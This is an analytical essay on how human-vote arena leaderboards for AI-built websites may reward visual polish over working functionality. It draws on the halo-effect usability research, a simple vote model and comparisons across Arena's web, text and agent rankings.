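# Visual appeal and working code in human-vote rankings of AI-generated websites

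## How website arenas turn votes into rankings

Website arenas are public platforms that rank AI models by the websites they build. A visitor types a request, two models each build a site for it, and the visitor votes for the better one before learning which model made which. Each such comparison is called a battle, and an arena is any platform that uses battles to rank models. The best-known website arena belongs to a company also named Arena, formerly LMArena. Design Arena and BigCodeArena run similar contests. Voters respond to both how a site looks and whether it works, usually with a single click, and it is unclear how much each affects the ranking.

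Arena opened its first website platform, WebDev Arena, in December 2024. The platform sends a user's request (Arena's example is "Build a simple chess game") to two models, along with fixed instructions that the user does not see. Each model's code runs in its own sandbox, a small, isolated virtual machine that starts in about 150 milliseconds. In *How Arena Collaborated with E2B to Build LLM Web Development Evals*, Tizkova (2025), writing for the company that supplies the sandboxes, warned that even small delays distort the voting results.

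The two chess games then appear side by side in the browser. The user can play both for as long as they like, or glance at them for five seconds, before choosing one site, the other, a tie, or "both bad". The models' names appear after the vote. Voters also see sites with errors, according to *Text Arena (Coding)*, a reference entry on these votes by the research group Epoch AI, so a broken site loses only if the voter marks it down.

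The format comes from Chatbot Arena, the company's older platform for text answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) justified the format by noting that it is hard to get a large crowd of users to apply the same rubric (a written list of criteria), whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. Without a rubric, each voter decides what "better" means. Some other benchmarks replace human voters with an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs.

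### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a single strength and predicts each contest from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the difference between two models' strengths matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It also weights each vote inversely to how often the platform paired those two models, as Chiang and colleagues describe, so that frequent pairings do not dominate the fit.

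Leaderboards print the strengths on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, write the conversion as 1000 plus 400 times the strength, with strengths in powers of ten instead of powers of e. For two models with printed scores A and B,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of about ten to one. A win rate of p corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points.

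If a model beats a rival in 76% of their battles, its odds of winning are 0.76/0.24, or about 3.17. The base-10 logarithm of those odds is 0.50, which is multiplied by 400 to give a rating gap of 200 points. The top two models on WebDev Arena were about that far apart in its first weeks. In *WebDev Arena*, a blog post of December 2024, the programmer Willison reproduced a leaderboard with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first at 1212.96 and Gemini-Exp-1206 second at 1016.74, a gap of 196 points that also predicts a win rate of about 76%. By December 4, 2026, the gap at the top had narrowed to 18 points, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 1,854 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 1,836, which predicts a win rate of 52.6% for Astra.

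Arena handles statistical noise with some care. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it is ranked, and scores come with confidence intervals. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* of December 2025, the models in second to fifth place scored between 1485 and 1465, with margins of 10 to 17 points, and the platform listed each of the four as possibly ranking anywhere from second to fifth. These margins account for chance variation in which votes came in, but collecting more votes would not address the possibility that voters reward something other than what the leaderboard's readers care about, which the margins leave out.

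A Bradley–Terry fit uses wins and losses, but a "both bad" vote, such as one cast because both chess games are broken, is neither. In their work with Arena's text votes, Moondra and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each model and discarded "both bad" votes. Early rating code for Chatbot Arena, copied into a forum thread that ehalit started, counted "both bad" as an ordinary tie. Neither treatment can lower both models' scores together. An arena score measures how a model does against its rivals, not how often its sites work.

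Votes also don't record why voters chose one site over another. Suppose model A's sites always look better, model B's always work better, and 70 out of 100 voters choose by looks and the other 30 by function. A finishes 147 points ahead. A would finish with the same lead if the two models' sites looked alike, A's worked better in 70 battles out of 100, and every voter picked the site that worked better. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the scores. The open-source ranking package that LMArena released can add measured features of presentation to the fit and estimate scores with those features held equal (style control), but the basic Bradley–Terry score doesn't include them.

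### What WebDev Arena asked for

WebDev Arena gave its models detailed instructions but gave its voters almost none. The models' instructions came in a system prompt, which is fixed text placed before the user's request. It described the model as "an expert frontend React engineer who is also a great UI/UX designer". The front end is the part of a web application that runs in the browser and is visible to the user, React is a widely used library for building it, and UI/UX stands for user interface and user experience. Some of the other instructions concerned function, such as making the app interactive, installing its dependencies, and putting all the code in one file. Others concerned appearance. The model had to style the page with Tailwind (a library of ready-made styles), keep to a consistent palette, space the components well, and use grey dashed boxes in place of images. The prompt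 also included a promise of a $1 million tip for a good job.

These rules probably limited how much the websites could differ in both appearance and function. Models shared a styling library and used grey boxes as the standard substitute for pictures, which removed much of what makes real websites look different. Keeping everything in a single file limited how much functionality a model could show, which Arena itself listed as a weakness. In one battle, Willison asked for a tool that finds the headings in a pasted web page, and began the request with "No React". Both models used React anyway because the platform's instructions called for it, and they produced apps with the same input fields and the same button. The apps' looks gave voters very little basis for choosing, so to choose sensibly they had to paste something in and press the button.

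A model's score also depends on the setup around it. Arena ran the same models with and without a requirement to return their code in a fixed data format. Gemini scored about 89 points higher without the requirement, enough to win five in eight battles against the constrained version. Arena's 2026 policy lets a model's provider choose the system prompt, so providers can presumably now include their own design advice.

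Looks can be expected to influence votes, and this is not in itself a flaw. Arena asked the models for good design, voters see the rendered page first, and one vote has to cover everything a voter cares about. Website design was also the largest category of prompts on WebDev Arena, at 15.3%, and for a request such as a florist's landing page, looking good is most of the job. Epoch AI describes the skill being tested as the ability to create an "appealing application that functions as the user intended", which seems a fair reading of the setup.

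### The move to Code Arena

In November 2025 the company moved its website battles to a new system, Code Arena, and switched the leaderboard over on November 12, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Models on Code Arena work as agents that plan, create and edit files, run commands, and revise their work in steps while the user watches the site being built. Arena started the new leaderboard without the old votes, arguing in its launch post that merging them would mix results from different environments and scoring systems. The 1,213 points of 2024 and the 1,854 of 2026 are therefore on different scales, and scores can only be meaningfully compared within the same leaderboard.

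The sites have become more complex. Code Arena launched with multi-file React apps only planned, and since February 26, 2026 its leaderboard has ranked them separately from standalone HTML pages. In July 2026 it added databases, logins and live deployment, with a separate Fullstack leaderboard. Until then, as Arena put it, Code Arena was "solely a frontend prototyping tool", so for most of the platform's history the comparisons did not cover whether a shop's checkout would record an order in a real database.

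Arena now says more about what voters should judge, though not consistently. In the launch post, Arena wrote that voters assess "functionality, usability, and fidelity as well as design, taste, and aesthetics". Functionality means that the app does what it is supposed to do, usability that it is clear, responsive and intuitive, and fidelity that it matches the requested design or behaviour, so these three criteria already partly cover appearance. According to the post, Arena also scores each model on all three, but the main leaderboard shows only one score. Trade press coverage simplified this further. InfoQ's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance* (2025) listed the three criteria, left out aesthetics, and described developers voting on "which implementations work better". Readers who knew the leaderboard only from that article would think it tested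 whether the software works.

The instructions on the site are looser than the launch post. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, has users vote for the output they prefer, and Arena's *How It Works* has them decide which answer best fits their needs. The only firm requirement for websites, according to an Arena help page, is that users preview both sites before the voting buttons appear. Opening the previews is enough, and the help page has no step for trying out the features. Votes cast after ten minutes of testing go into the same fit as votes cast after a brief look at each page.

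Voters also differ in what they can check. Code Arena lets them inspect the code, but those with little coding experience can judge only the running site. When the company launched multi-file apps on Product Hunt, a self-described "low-coder" replied that they would need a preview to choose between two results.

### One chess game, several qualities

Arena published a Code Arena user's request for a chess game that highlights legal moves, allows piece capture, detects check and checkmate, keeps a move history, and offers an optional computer opponent. Suppose a model responds with a handsome walnut board and finely drawn pieces. Highlighting, capture and the move history all work, but the game never detects checkmate, and the button for the computer opponent does nothing.

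Visual appeal is how good the site looks, including its layout, typography, colour, imagery and polish. The walnut board looks very good. Functional correctness is whether the requested features work when somebody uses the site, and here two of them do not. Requirement alignment measures this as the share of the stated requirements that the running site meets, here three out of five, or 60%. Usability is how well the site responds to users, guides them and recovers from errors. If the page never shows whose turn it is, and an illegal move snaps back without explanation, usability is poor even though the rules engine correctly rejected the move.

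These categories overlap. Highlighting can be coded correctly but go unnoticed by players because its colour is too faint. Another published request was for a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows, where the period look is itself a requirement. A page that fails to load is both ugly and broken, so a vote against it may reflect either fault or both. Arena has listed visual quality and execution success among the breakdowns it may add to its rankings, so the company evidently thinks it can separate them at least roughly.

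### What a bias toward looks could be

Suppose the rival model built a plain grey board on which all five features work, and the voter picks the walnut one. At least three different things may have happened, and "bias toward looks" could describe any of them.

The voter may know that checkmate is missing and still prefer the site with the walnut board, perhaps because they wanted a mock-up to show a friend. Such voters aren't mistaken about either site, but they value looks more than the ranking's readers do. The ranking page carries the question "Which model is the best at building web apps?", and it can mislead someone choosing a model for production software if they assume the answer fits their needs. The ranking also depends on who votes, because a single score averages over people who want different things. Moondra and colleagues found this in about 89,000 text comparisons from Arena,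 where rankings fitted to one language separated the models far more sharply than the global ranking did. Text votes cannot show whether website voters divide in a similar way between people who want a prototype and people who want a product.

Or the voter may have missed the defect. Checkmate comes at the end of a game, about twenty minutes in, and few people will play two full games of chess to cast one vote. Even a voter who cares only about function may try three moves on each board, find that both work, and reasonably choose the nicer-looking one. This sort of error should become more common as requests get more complex, because a voter will notice a broken menu on a landing page at the first click but may never notice a wrong total in an accounting tool.

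The remaining possibility is that the walnut board changed the voter's belief about how well the game works. The voter takes the polish as a sign of care and assumes that whoever drew the pieces also got the rules right, so the site seems to work better than it does. This can happen even to someone who has tested part of the site, if they dismiss a stutter as a quirk on the attractive site but would call it a bug on the plain one.

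All three produce the same vote, and they can occur together, since a voter who hasn't tested a feature may assume from the site's polish that it works. Experiments could distinguish them. If voters were told that checkmate is missing, those who simply value looks more would keep their choice, while those who missed the defect or trusted the polish might switch. To separate those last two groups, researchers could keep the broken code, replace the walnut board with the grey one, and ask new people whether the game works. Ratings of function should stay the same if people merely overlook the defect, but drop if looks shape their beliefs about whether the game works.

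The remedies differ too. Readers whose priorities differ from the voters' need a separate score for function. Longer trials or automated tests would catch defects that voters miss. But when an attractive design makes voters think a site works better than it does, asking them to rate function separately may not help much, because the same mistaken belief will affect that rating.

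## How looks can sway a judgment of whether a site works

The idea that polish makes people overrate how well something works is much older than website arenas. It is an example of what psychologists call the halo effect, in which a trait that people notice early, such as a person's beauty, influences how they judge traits they haven't seen yet. Sauer and Sonderegger (2022), in *Visual aesthetics and user experience*, explain that this can happen with products because people see how a product looks almost at once but have to use it for a while before they can judge its usability. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested the idea on cash machines, online shops, phones and a coffee machine. Their results conflict, and nearly all of them concern usability (ease, speed, clarity), which is closely related to whether a feature works but not the same.

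### Cash machines that looked easy to use

Kurosu and Kashimura (1995), in *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, asked 26 designers, engineers and secretaries to arrange the same keys and displays on a cash-machine screen as they thought best. Then 252 students rated each of the 26 layouts on ten-point scales for beauty and for how easy it looked to use. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.589, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

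The researchers also measured seven features that interface designers believed would make the machine easier to use, such as grouping keys by function and placing the cancel key far from the rest. Six of them had little relation to how easy the students thought a layout looked. The seventh, the arrangement of the number keys, had a coefficient of 0.730, which was higher than the one for beauty. Designers favoured the familiar telephone pattern for these keys. So the students did respond to at least one functional feature, which they could see at a glance.

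The students in this study judged beauty and ease of use from the same printed layouts, without using a cash machine. A tidy layout may look both attractive and easy to use without either impression causing the other. Grishin and Gillan (2019) add in *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* that layouts could seem beautiful because they look easy to use, rather than the reverse.

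In *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) had 132 engineering students in Israel rate nine of the layouts. Each student then carried out 11 tasks, such as withdrawing cash, on a simulated cash machine whose layout that student had rated as beautiful, middling or ugly. For half of the students, the researchers made the machine worse by adding delays that averaged nine seconds per task, making some buttons ignore the first press, and disabling one shortcut.

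Tasks took an average of 37.5 seconds on the worse machine and 23.5 on the better one, or about seven minutes for the whole set instead of a little over four. The layout's beauty had a statistically significant effect on how usable the students said the machine was, but the delays and the buttons that didn't work did not. Among the 124 students in the analysis, the correlation between rated beauty and rated usability was 0.66 before use and 0.71 after it.

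Students were no faster on the beautiful layouts than on the ugly ones, which counts against the objection that differences in key placement made the beautiful ones easier to use. A better objection is that no student tried both the good and the bad machine, so those who used only the slow one may have thought a nine-second wait was normal for a cash machine. The gap between ratings of beautiful and ugly layouts also narrowed with use, clearly for beauty and more weakly for usability. Experience may have slightly weakened the halo effect, or extreme first ratings may just have moved toward the middle, as they tend to when people rate something again.

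### Opinions formed in 50 milliseconds

People form an opinion of a web page's looks before they have time to try anything on it. The best-known evidence comes from three experiments that Lindgaard and colleagues published in 2006, summarised in *The role of visual complexity and prototypicality regarding first impression of websites* (Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues, 2012). In one, 22 people twice rated the visual appeal of 100 pages after seeing each for half a second, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.97. In another, with 31 other people, ratings after half a second correlated at 0.98 with ratings after unlimited viewing. In the last, with 40 people, ratings after 50 milliseconds correlated at 0.97 with ratings after 500 milliseconds.

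These figures are very high, but they measure only appeal. An arena voter probably knows which of two sites looks better almost as soon as both have loaded, and is unlikely to change their mind by looking longer. The figures don't show that the voter has also decided which site works. In a later experiment closer to that question, Lindgaard and colleagues, the same group, showed pages to 48 people for 50 milliseconds and asked about appeal, trustworthiness and usability. Appeal was the main influence on all three answers, as would be expected when people had time to judge only how a page looked.

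Those early guesses about usability seem to match people's judgments after use only in part. In *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability*, 57 people rated websites' usability from screenshots and again after using the sites, and the first ratings were not a valid indicator of the second. In the cash-machine study, the students' ratings of beauty before and after use correlated at 0.62, but their ratings of usability correlated at only 0.48. Voters who test both sites will therefore probably revise their view of function more than their view of looks.

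### Experiments in which looks made no difference

In *Is beautiful really usable?*, Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) built four versions of an online clothes shop by combining an attractive or unattractive design with good or bad usability. Each of their 80 participants looked for specific items in one version. The attractive design did not lead people to rate the shop as more usable, but people who had struggled with a badly organised shop rated it less beautiful afterwards. In *Is beautiful usable?*, team member Bargas-Avila (2012) attributes the lower beauty ratings to the frustration people felt when using the badly organised shops.

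This reversed effect makes it harder to measure the two qualities separately. If a voter says that one of two sites looks worse, the reason may be a button that didn't respond. Some of the apparent preference for good looks in the votes could therefore be a reaction to how well the sites work.

Grishin and Gillan expected looks to matter at first but less with practice. They built four versions of a patient portal for a medical practice. Each person used one version on four consecutive days to find a glucose reading, find the balance owed, and book an appointment. Among the 117 people who completed all four days, the version's usability affected their usability ratings, but its looks did not, even on the first day.

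Within each version of the portal, people who thought the site more attractive also tended to call it more usable, with first-day correlations between 0.26 and 0.55 on one standard scale of beauty. Everyone in a group had used the same version, so these differences came from the people, some of whom may give high marks for everything. That is a reason to rely less on figures like Tractinsky's 0.71. In *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty*, Hassenzahl and Monk (2010) make the related argument that people with little experience of a product infer its usability from their overall opinion of how good it is.

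On the harder versions of the portal, people succeeded at fewer than a third as many tasks as on the easier ones. Over the four days, usability ratings rose even though success rates did not. Participants did get faster, and Grishin and Gillan suspect that the ratings partly reflected that improvement.

Sauer and Sonderegger ran the longest of these experiments. They invited 110 people, mostly psychology students, to operate a coffee machine once a week for seven weeks, again in four versions. Appearance had no effect on how usable people thought the machine was. But in reviewing earlier work, they describe the effect of looks as highly robust within a single session and say it may vanish over longer use. An arena battle is a single, usually short session, so fading over weeks would not reduce the effect's influence on the leaderboard.

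### Same functions, different looks

Some experiments changed only the appearance, which makes them easier to interpret. Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) gave each of 60 teenagers one of two simulated mobile phones that worked identically but looked very different. Those with the attractive phone rated it as more usable, even after doing ordinary phone tasks on it.

Perrig, Ueffing and colleagues (2023), in *Smartphone app aesthetics influence users' experience and performance*, compared two variants of a web app for a fictional event agency. The attractive variant was symmetrical, blue and grey, and used a single font. The unattractive one had six colours, three fonts (one of them Comic Sans) and off-centre elements. Both had the same content and legible text. The researchers randomly assigned 281 people to one variant, asked them to explore it, and then tested them on what it contained. People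 rated the attractive variant as more usable.

Looks swayed the teenagers and the engineering students even though both groups had used the product. The teenagers had completed their tasks and still favoured the pretty phone, and the students had sat through the delays. The clothes shop and the portal may have shown no such effect because their faults were bad enough to outweigh everything else. The null results also come from small samples. With 80 participants, a plain comparison of two groups of 40 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and will often miss a smaller one. The same caution applies to Tractinsky's finding that real usability made no difference. Together, the experiments make a halo effect quite plausible for features that work but that people haven't tested, though its size remains very uncertain.

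A higher usability rating for the prettier version can be correct. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 3,025 participants, Thielsch and colleagues (2019) found that attractive interfaces slightly improved people's performance, by 0.12 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random user of the attractive version outperforms a random user of the plain one about 53% of the time. A newer meta-analysis by Schlamann, Nestler and Thielsch, covering 31 studies and 18,794 people, found a larger benefit, small to medium in size, according to the University of Wuppertal's *Aesthetics as a performance booster* (2026). Clear spacing and consistent colours help people find things. A voter who expects the better-looking site to be somewhat easier to use is probably right on average. But good design only helps people use functions that exist, so it can't make up for a missing one, such as a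 checkmate rule.

### From rating one interface to choosing between two

Most participants in these experiments used one version and rated it alone. Arena voters see two sites side by side, which could either weaken or strengthen the influence of looks. A voter can notice that one site responds at once while the other hangs, whereas the students with the slow cash machine had no faster one to compare it with. But seeing the sites together also makes the difference in looks plainer. Voters can see that difference at a glance, but they will notice a difference in function only if they try the same feature on both sites.

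How people test the sites is a larger difference. The researchers gave participants tasks, so anyone using the badly organised clothes shop was bound to run into its bad organisation, whereas arena voters decide for themselves what to try and when to stop. Having a task seems to change how people judge. In a newsletter about one such experiment, the consultancy Human Factors International reports that participants who had to search for something rated all four versions of a site lower than participants who explored freely. The null results from the shop and the portal therefore apply better to diligent voters than to those who scroll through both pages and vote. The closest evidence on voters who only scroll is the work on screenshots and first impressions.

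The faults also differ in kind. Everyone could complete the cash-machine tasks, even if slowly. On an AI-generated chess site, the button for playing against the computer may do nothing at all. Voters who press it will surely hold that against the site more than a few seconds' delay, while those who don't press it have no sign that anything is wrong. Whether a voter has found the fault therefore probably matters more in an arena than it did in the laboratory.

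Looks could, however, sway voters a good deal less in a typical battle than in these experiments, where the ugly versions were very ugly. Perrig and colleagues set out to maximise the difference in looks between their two variants. Two leading models that build the same site are unlikely to differ as much as a tidy blue page and a lopsided one in Comic Sans, especially if both use the same styling library, as on WebDev Arena. Voters also wrote the request themselves and may care about the answer in a way that paid participants or students earning course credit do not.

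### A simple model of a vote

A small model shows how much depends on voters finding the fault. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any arena. Suppose that one site works and the other is prettier, but its main feature fails. Voters who find the fault choose the working site 90% of the time. Voters who don't find it choose the working site only 30% of the time, because as far as they know both sites work and the other one looks better. If a share q of voters finds the fault, then

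P(working site wins) = 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

The working site loses overall whenever q is below one third. Converting win rates to arena points gives the size of the lead or deficit.

| Share of voters who find the fault | Working site wins | Its lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −147 |
| 20% | 42% | −56 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | +70 |
| 100% | 90% | +382 |

At q = 0.2, the working site trails by about 56 points, even though nine in ten of the voters who know the facts prefer it. Voters can together rank the broken site first even if none of them is careless and all of them prefer a working site to a pretty one.

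"Bias toward looks" can mean different priorities, missed defects or misplaced trust in polish, and the model also shows why each needs a different remedy. If voters are missing the defect, q is low, and anything that gets them to test more will help. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.5, say by showing voters a short list of the requested features to try, would turn a 56-point deficit into a 70-point lead.

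More testing does little if voters care less about function than the leaderboard's readers do. Suppose only 40% of voters who find the fault choose the working site, because the rest wanted a mock-up and don't mind the fault. The 0.9 in the formula becomes 0.4, and the working site loses 60 to 40 even if every voter finds the fault. In that case, only a separate score for function would help the leaderboard's readers.

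The halo effect mainly affects voters who haven't found the fault. They choose the prettier site partly because they like it and partly because they assume it works better. If they stopped making that assumption, and the share of them voting for the working site rose from 30% to 40%, the two sites would tie at q = 0.2. The halo may also lower q by making voters less likely to find the fault, since people who already believe a site works have less reason to check.

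It also limits how much a separate question about function can help. Suppose the platform asks which site works better, and q is still 0.2. The 20% who found the fault all name the working site. If the other 80% guess evenly, the working site wins with 60% of the answers. But if polish sways them so that only 35% of them name the working site, it gets 48% of all answers, and the broken site wins on function as well as on looks.

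These figures cover only battles in which one site works and the other is prettier but broken. In most battles, both sites may work or both may fail. Suppose that models A and B are evenly matched in nine battles out of ten, and in the tenth A's site works while B's is prettier but broken. If a fifth of voters find the fault (q = 0.2), A wins 49.2% of all battles and trails by about 6 rating points. If every voter found it, A would win 54% and lead by about 28. That swing of about 33 points is much smaller than the table's figures suggest, but still larger than the 18 points between the top two models on the web leaderboard in December 2026.

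### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The cleanest test would be to take sites from real battles and change only the styling, keeping the code that controls their behaviour. Each site would have four versions: working and polished, working and plain, broken and polished, and broken and plain. Real arena voters would see pairs of these in ordinary battles, without being told that anything was different, because a warning would make them test more than they normally do.

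If a broken site wins more often in its polished version than in its plain one against the same working rival, only looks can have changed the vote. To find out why, the platform would need to log whether each voter triggered the broken feature and ask after the vote whether they thought it worked. The logs would give q directly and show whether polish makes people test less. If voters who never triggered the feature were more likely to say it worked in the polished version, that would be the halo effect. Voters who triggered it, said it was broken, and still chose the polished site would be showing that they value looks more than that feature.

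Restyling can hide a working button, for example by making its colour too faint, so the researchers would have to confirm that people can operate the plain and polished versions equally well, and rerun the same functional tests on both. Perrig and colleagues took a similar precaution by holding both variants to the same minimum standard of contrast. Collecting enough votes would not be very hard. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 votes for each styling, and detecting one from 50% to 60% takes about 400, while Arena already requires 1,000 votes before it ranks a model.

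Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, applied this design to AI agents that browse the web. They saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, picked one item on each page, and changed only its CSS, the code that controls styling and placement, leaving its text and functions the same. They made 48 variants with different colours, fonts, sizes, positions and degrees of blur, ran four agents 50 times on each, and recorded how often the agent clicked the altered item.

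A high-contrast background raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average, and enlarging the item from 0.8 to 1.5 times its normal size raised it by 20 points. OpenAI's agent clicked the unaltered item in 36.4% of trials and the same item on an orange background in 49.6%. Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect. Because the item's content never changed, Yu and colleagues could attribute the extra clicks to its presentation, which ordinary arena votes don't allow.

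The agents were choosing an item to click, such as a laptop or a hotel, and a bright background may only have caught their attention. They weren't judging quality or whether a website worked, and their click rates can't be used to predict how human voters would choose. Still, the results are a reason to run the same check on any AI judge that looks at rendered pages before assuming that styling sways it less than it sways people.

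## What the platforms' vote records and rankings show

Without such an experiment on human voters, arenas' existing vote records offer some clues. Arenas have collected hundreds of thousands of website votes from people using them normally, but each record contains little more than the request, the two models and the outcome.

### Sites that visibly failed

Arena published its first analysis of website votes in early 2025, a few months after WebDev Arena opened. Arena found that 26% of the votes were ties, compared with 35% on Chatbot Arena. Voters picked a winner in the other 74%. The ties included "both bad" votes, which made up 18% of all votes, so ordinary ties made up only about 8%.

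Arena took this to mean that websites are easier to tell apart than text answers. That is probably true, but voters could be telling them apart by looks, function or both. A voter who finds that two dashboards work equally well can still prefer one colour scheme, so differences in looks alone would reduce the number of ties.

Arena attributed many of the "both bad" votes to faults in the code. Models used libraries that didn't exist or that they hadn't imported, wrote code that wouldn't compile, or mishandled state, the app's running record of things like whose turn it is in a game. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, was the main source of these faults.

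So voters did punish failures they could see, which limits how much good design can raise a model's ranking. Suppose a model's sites visibly fail in 20% of battles, and it loses all of those to a rival whose sites always load. To win half of all battles, it has to win 62.5% of the rest, equivalent to an 89-point rating lead when its sites work. For comparison, 82 points separated first place from fifth on the web leaderboard in December 2026.

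This evidence is limited, though, because a page that fails to load also looks bad, so a vote against it could reflect either problem. Faults in how a page manages state are more informative, since the page may look fine until someone uses it, but Arena didn't say how many "both bad" votes these faults caused.

The 18% also doesn't show how often one site worked and the other didn't, the case that matters most here. If each site failed independently of the other, a failure rate of 42% would produce double failures in 18% of battles, and exactly one site would fail in another 49%. If sites failed only in pairs, on requests that neither model could handle, 18% of sites would fail and no battle would have exactly one failure. The real share of battles with exactly one failure is probably somewhere between 0 and 49%.

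Vote records don't show faults that voters miss. If the pie chart in a cryptocurrency tracker doesn't match the user's holdings and the voter never compares them, a win for that site is recorded like any other.

Visible failures may also matter less now than in 2025, because Code Arena's agents can fix errors before voters see the result. As crashes become rarer, a larger share of the remaining faults will be ones that voters find only if they look for them.

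A large share of the early votes on WebDev Arena came from sample prompts on its main screen, not from requests the voters had written themselves. Arena removed the duplicates, which cut the data from 103,096 votes to 61,473, and fitted the scores again. The order of the models stayed the same apart from a few minor swaps involving DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

People who click on a ready-made prompt may be more casual than other voters and more easily swayed by looks. If so, removing 40% of the votes should have lowered the ranking of the models with the best-looking sites, and evidently they didn't fall far. But the comparison can't detect a bias that both groups share. The order can also stay the same while individual scores change by 20 or 30 points, if the gaps between models are wide.

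### Marketing pages, games and simulations

If some models score well mainly because of design, they should rank higher on requests where looks matter most. The 2025 analysis contains a few hints of this. Arena sorted the prompts into 11 broad categories. After website design, the largest were games (12.1%) and clones of existing products (11.6%). Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked near the bottom for games and much higher elsewhere. Within website design, DeepSeek-R1 did much better on job boards, which usually need working search and filters, than on portfolio sites, which mostly need to look good.

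In a larger 2026 analysis, Arena grouped more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts, collected over five months, into seven categories. It gave the share of prompts for only two categories.

| Category | Typical requests |
|---|---|
| Reference-based design (about 29%) | Sites modelled on a known product or interface |
| Brand, marketing and informational websites | Landing pages, portfolios, blogs |
| Data and analytics applications | Dashboards, admin panels, trackers |
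| Consumer products and platforms | Shops, booking sites, chat apps |
| Gaming | Browser games with rules and scoring |
| Simulations (about 15.3%) | Physics demos, financial calculators |
| Content creation and editing tools | Drawing tools, logo makers |

The requests vary widely in how much a voter can judge by eye. One user wanted an animation of padel, a racket sport, on a website's main page, which a voter can judge by watching. Another wanted an app that graphs a function with its first and second derivatives and lets the user drag a point along the curve. A voter who doesn't remember calculus could easily pick an attractive app that draws the wrong curve.

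Arena then compared leading models' ranks across the categories. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 High was especially strong in simulations and games. Meta's Muse Spark stood out in marketing sites, reference-based designs and consumer apps. Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking ranked high in all seven categories.

The categories differ in much more than their demand for looks, so their rankings don't establish that Muse Spark made prettier sites and GPT-5.5 made sites that worked better. A simulation needs correct mathematics and usually a longer program. A marketing page has few features that can break, so a model that writes buggy code would rank relatively well there even if every voter tested everything. People who ask for games may have different tastes from people who ask for landing pages, and games need good graphics too. The categories also overlap, since a dashboard modelled on a well-known product counts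 in two of them.

The mix of requests also affects the overall ranking. Arena reports that the share of prompts for marketing sites, data applications and consumer apps is growing, while the share for games and simulations is shrinking. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles over marketing sites and 45% of its battles over games. If 30% of its battles are over marketing sites and the rest are over games, it wins 49.5% overall and trails its rivals by about 3 rating points. If the split is even, it wins 52.5% and leads by about 17. Its rating would rise by about 20 points without any change in its sites or the voters' standards.

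### The same models on other leaderboards

Arena also ranks models on less visual tasks. In the coding category of its text leaderboard, voters compare written answers. If a model does much better on websites than on text coding, one possible reason is that its sites look good.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, fits that description. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, covers the week ending September 6. Kimi K3 was fifth on the front-end leaderboard with 1674 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was eighth with 1629. That 45-point lead on websites is enough to win about 56% of battles. In text coding, Fable 5 was third with 1551 and Kimi K3 sixth with 1542, but those scores have margins of error of 8 and 9 points, so the two models were practically tied.

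Claude Fable 5.1 entered the front-end leaderboard that week in second place with 1762 points, 133 more than Fable 5. With that lead, it would be expected to win 68% of battles against the older model. On the overall text leaderboard the two were nearly level, at 1504 and 1507. Anthropic may have improved the model's visual taste, or coding skills that everyday text questions don't test. Part of the gain could also come from a different setting, because Fable 5.1 is listed as "max" and Fable 5 has no such label.

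According to Arena's changelog, Kimi K3 was on the agent leaderboard by July 27, Fable 5.1 joined the text and web leaderboards on September 2, and Fable 5's web score now counts only votes from July 1 onward. On June 19, before that change, Fable 5's web score was 1654, which is 25 points higher than its September score. That difference is more than half of Kimi K3's lead over Fable 5.

Arena's agent leaderboard differs most from its website votes. People give one agent a task from their own work instead of comparing two outputs. Arena assigns models to these sessions at random and estimates a model's effect as the average outcome in that model's sessions minus the average across all models. For the coding ranking, the outcomes are task completion, praise versus complaints, how well the agent follows the user's corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line.

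By late 2026, newer models had taken most of the top places. The table combines three Arena rankings: the December 4 web leaderboard for standalone HTML pages, the November 22 text leaderboard for software and IT questions (Arena, 2026), and the November 22 *Coding Index* (2026) for agents.

| Model | Web pages | Software and IT questions | Agent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1st | Not in top 15 | 6th |
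| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3rd | 11th | 13th |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4th | 15th | 8th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th | 9th | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6th | Not in top 15 | 1st |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 7th | 4th | 4th |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10th | 1st | 7th |

OpenAI has the top four models for web pages, but none of them is in the top five for agent coding. Fable 5.2, sixth for web pages, leads agent coding by 107 points. Fable 5.1 was tenth for agent coding, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th, although it was 14th on software and IT questions. Eleven models are in the top 15 for both web pages and agent coding, but their ranks on the two lists are barely correlated (about 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). The full lists, of 165 and 69 models, probably agree much more because they include many weak models.

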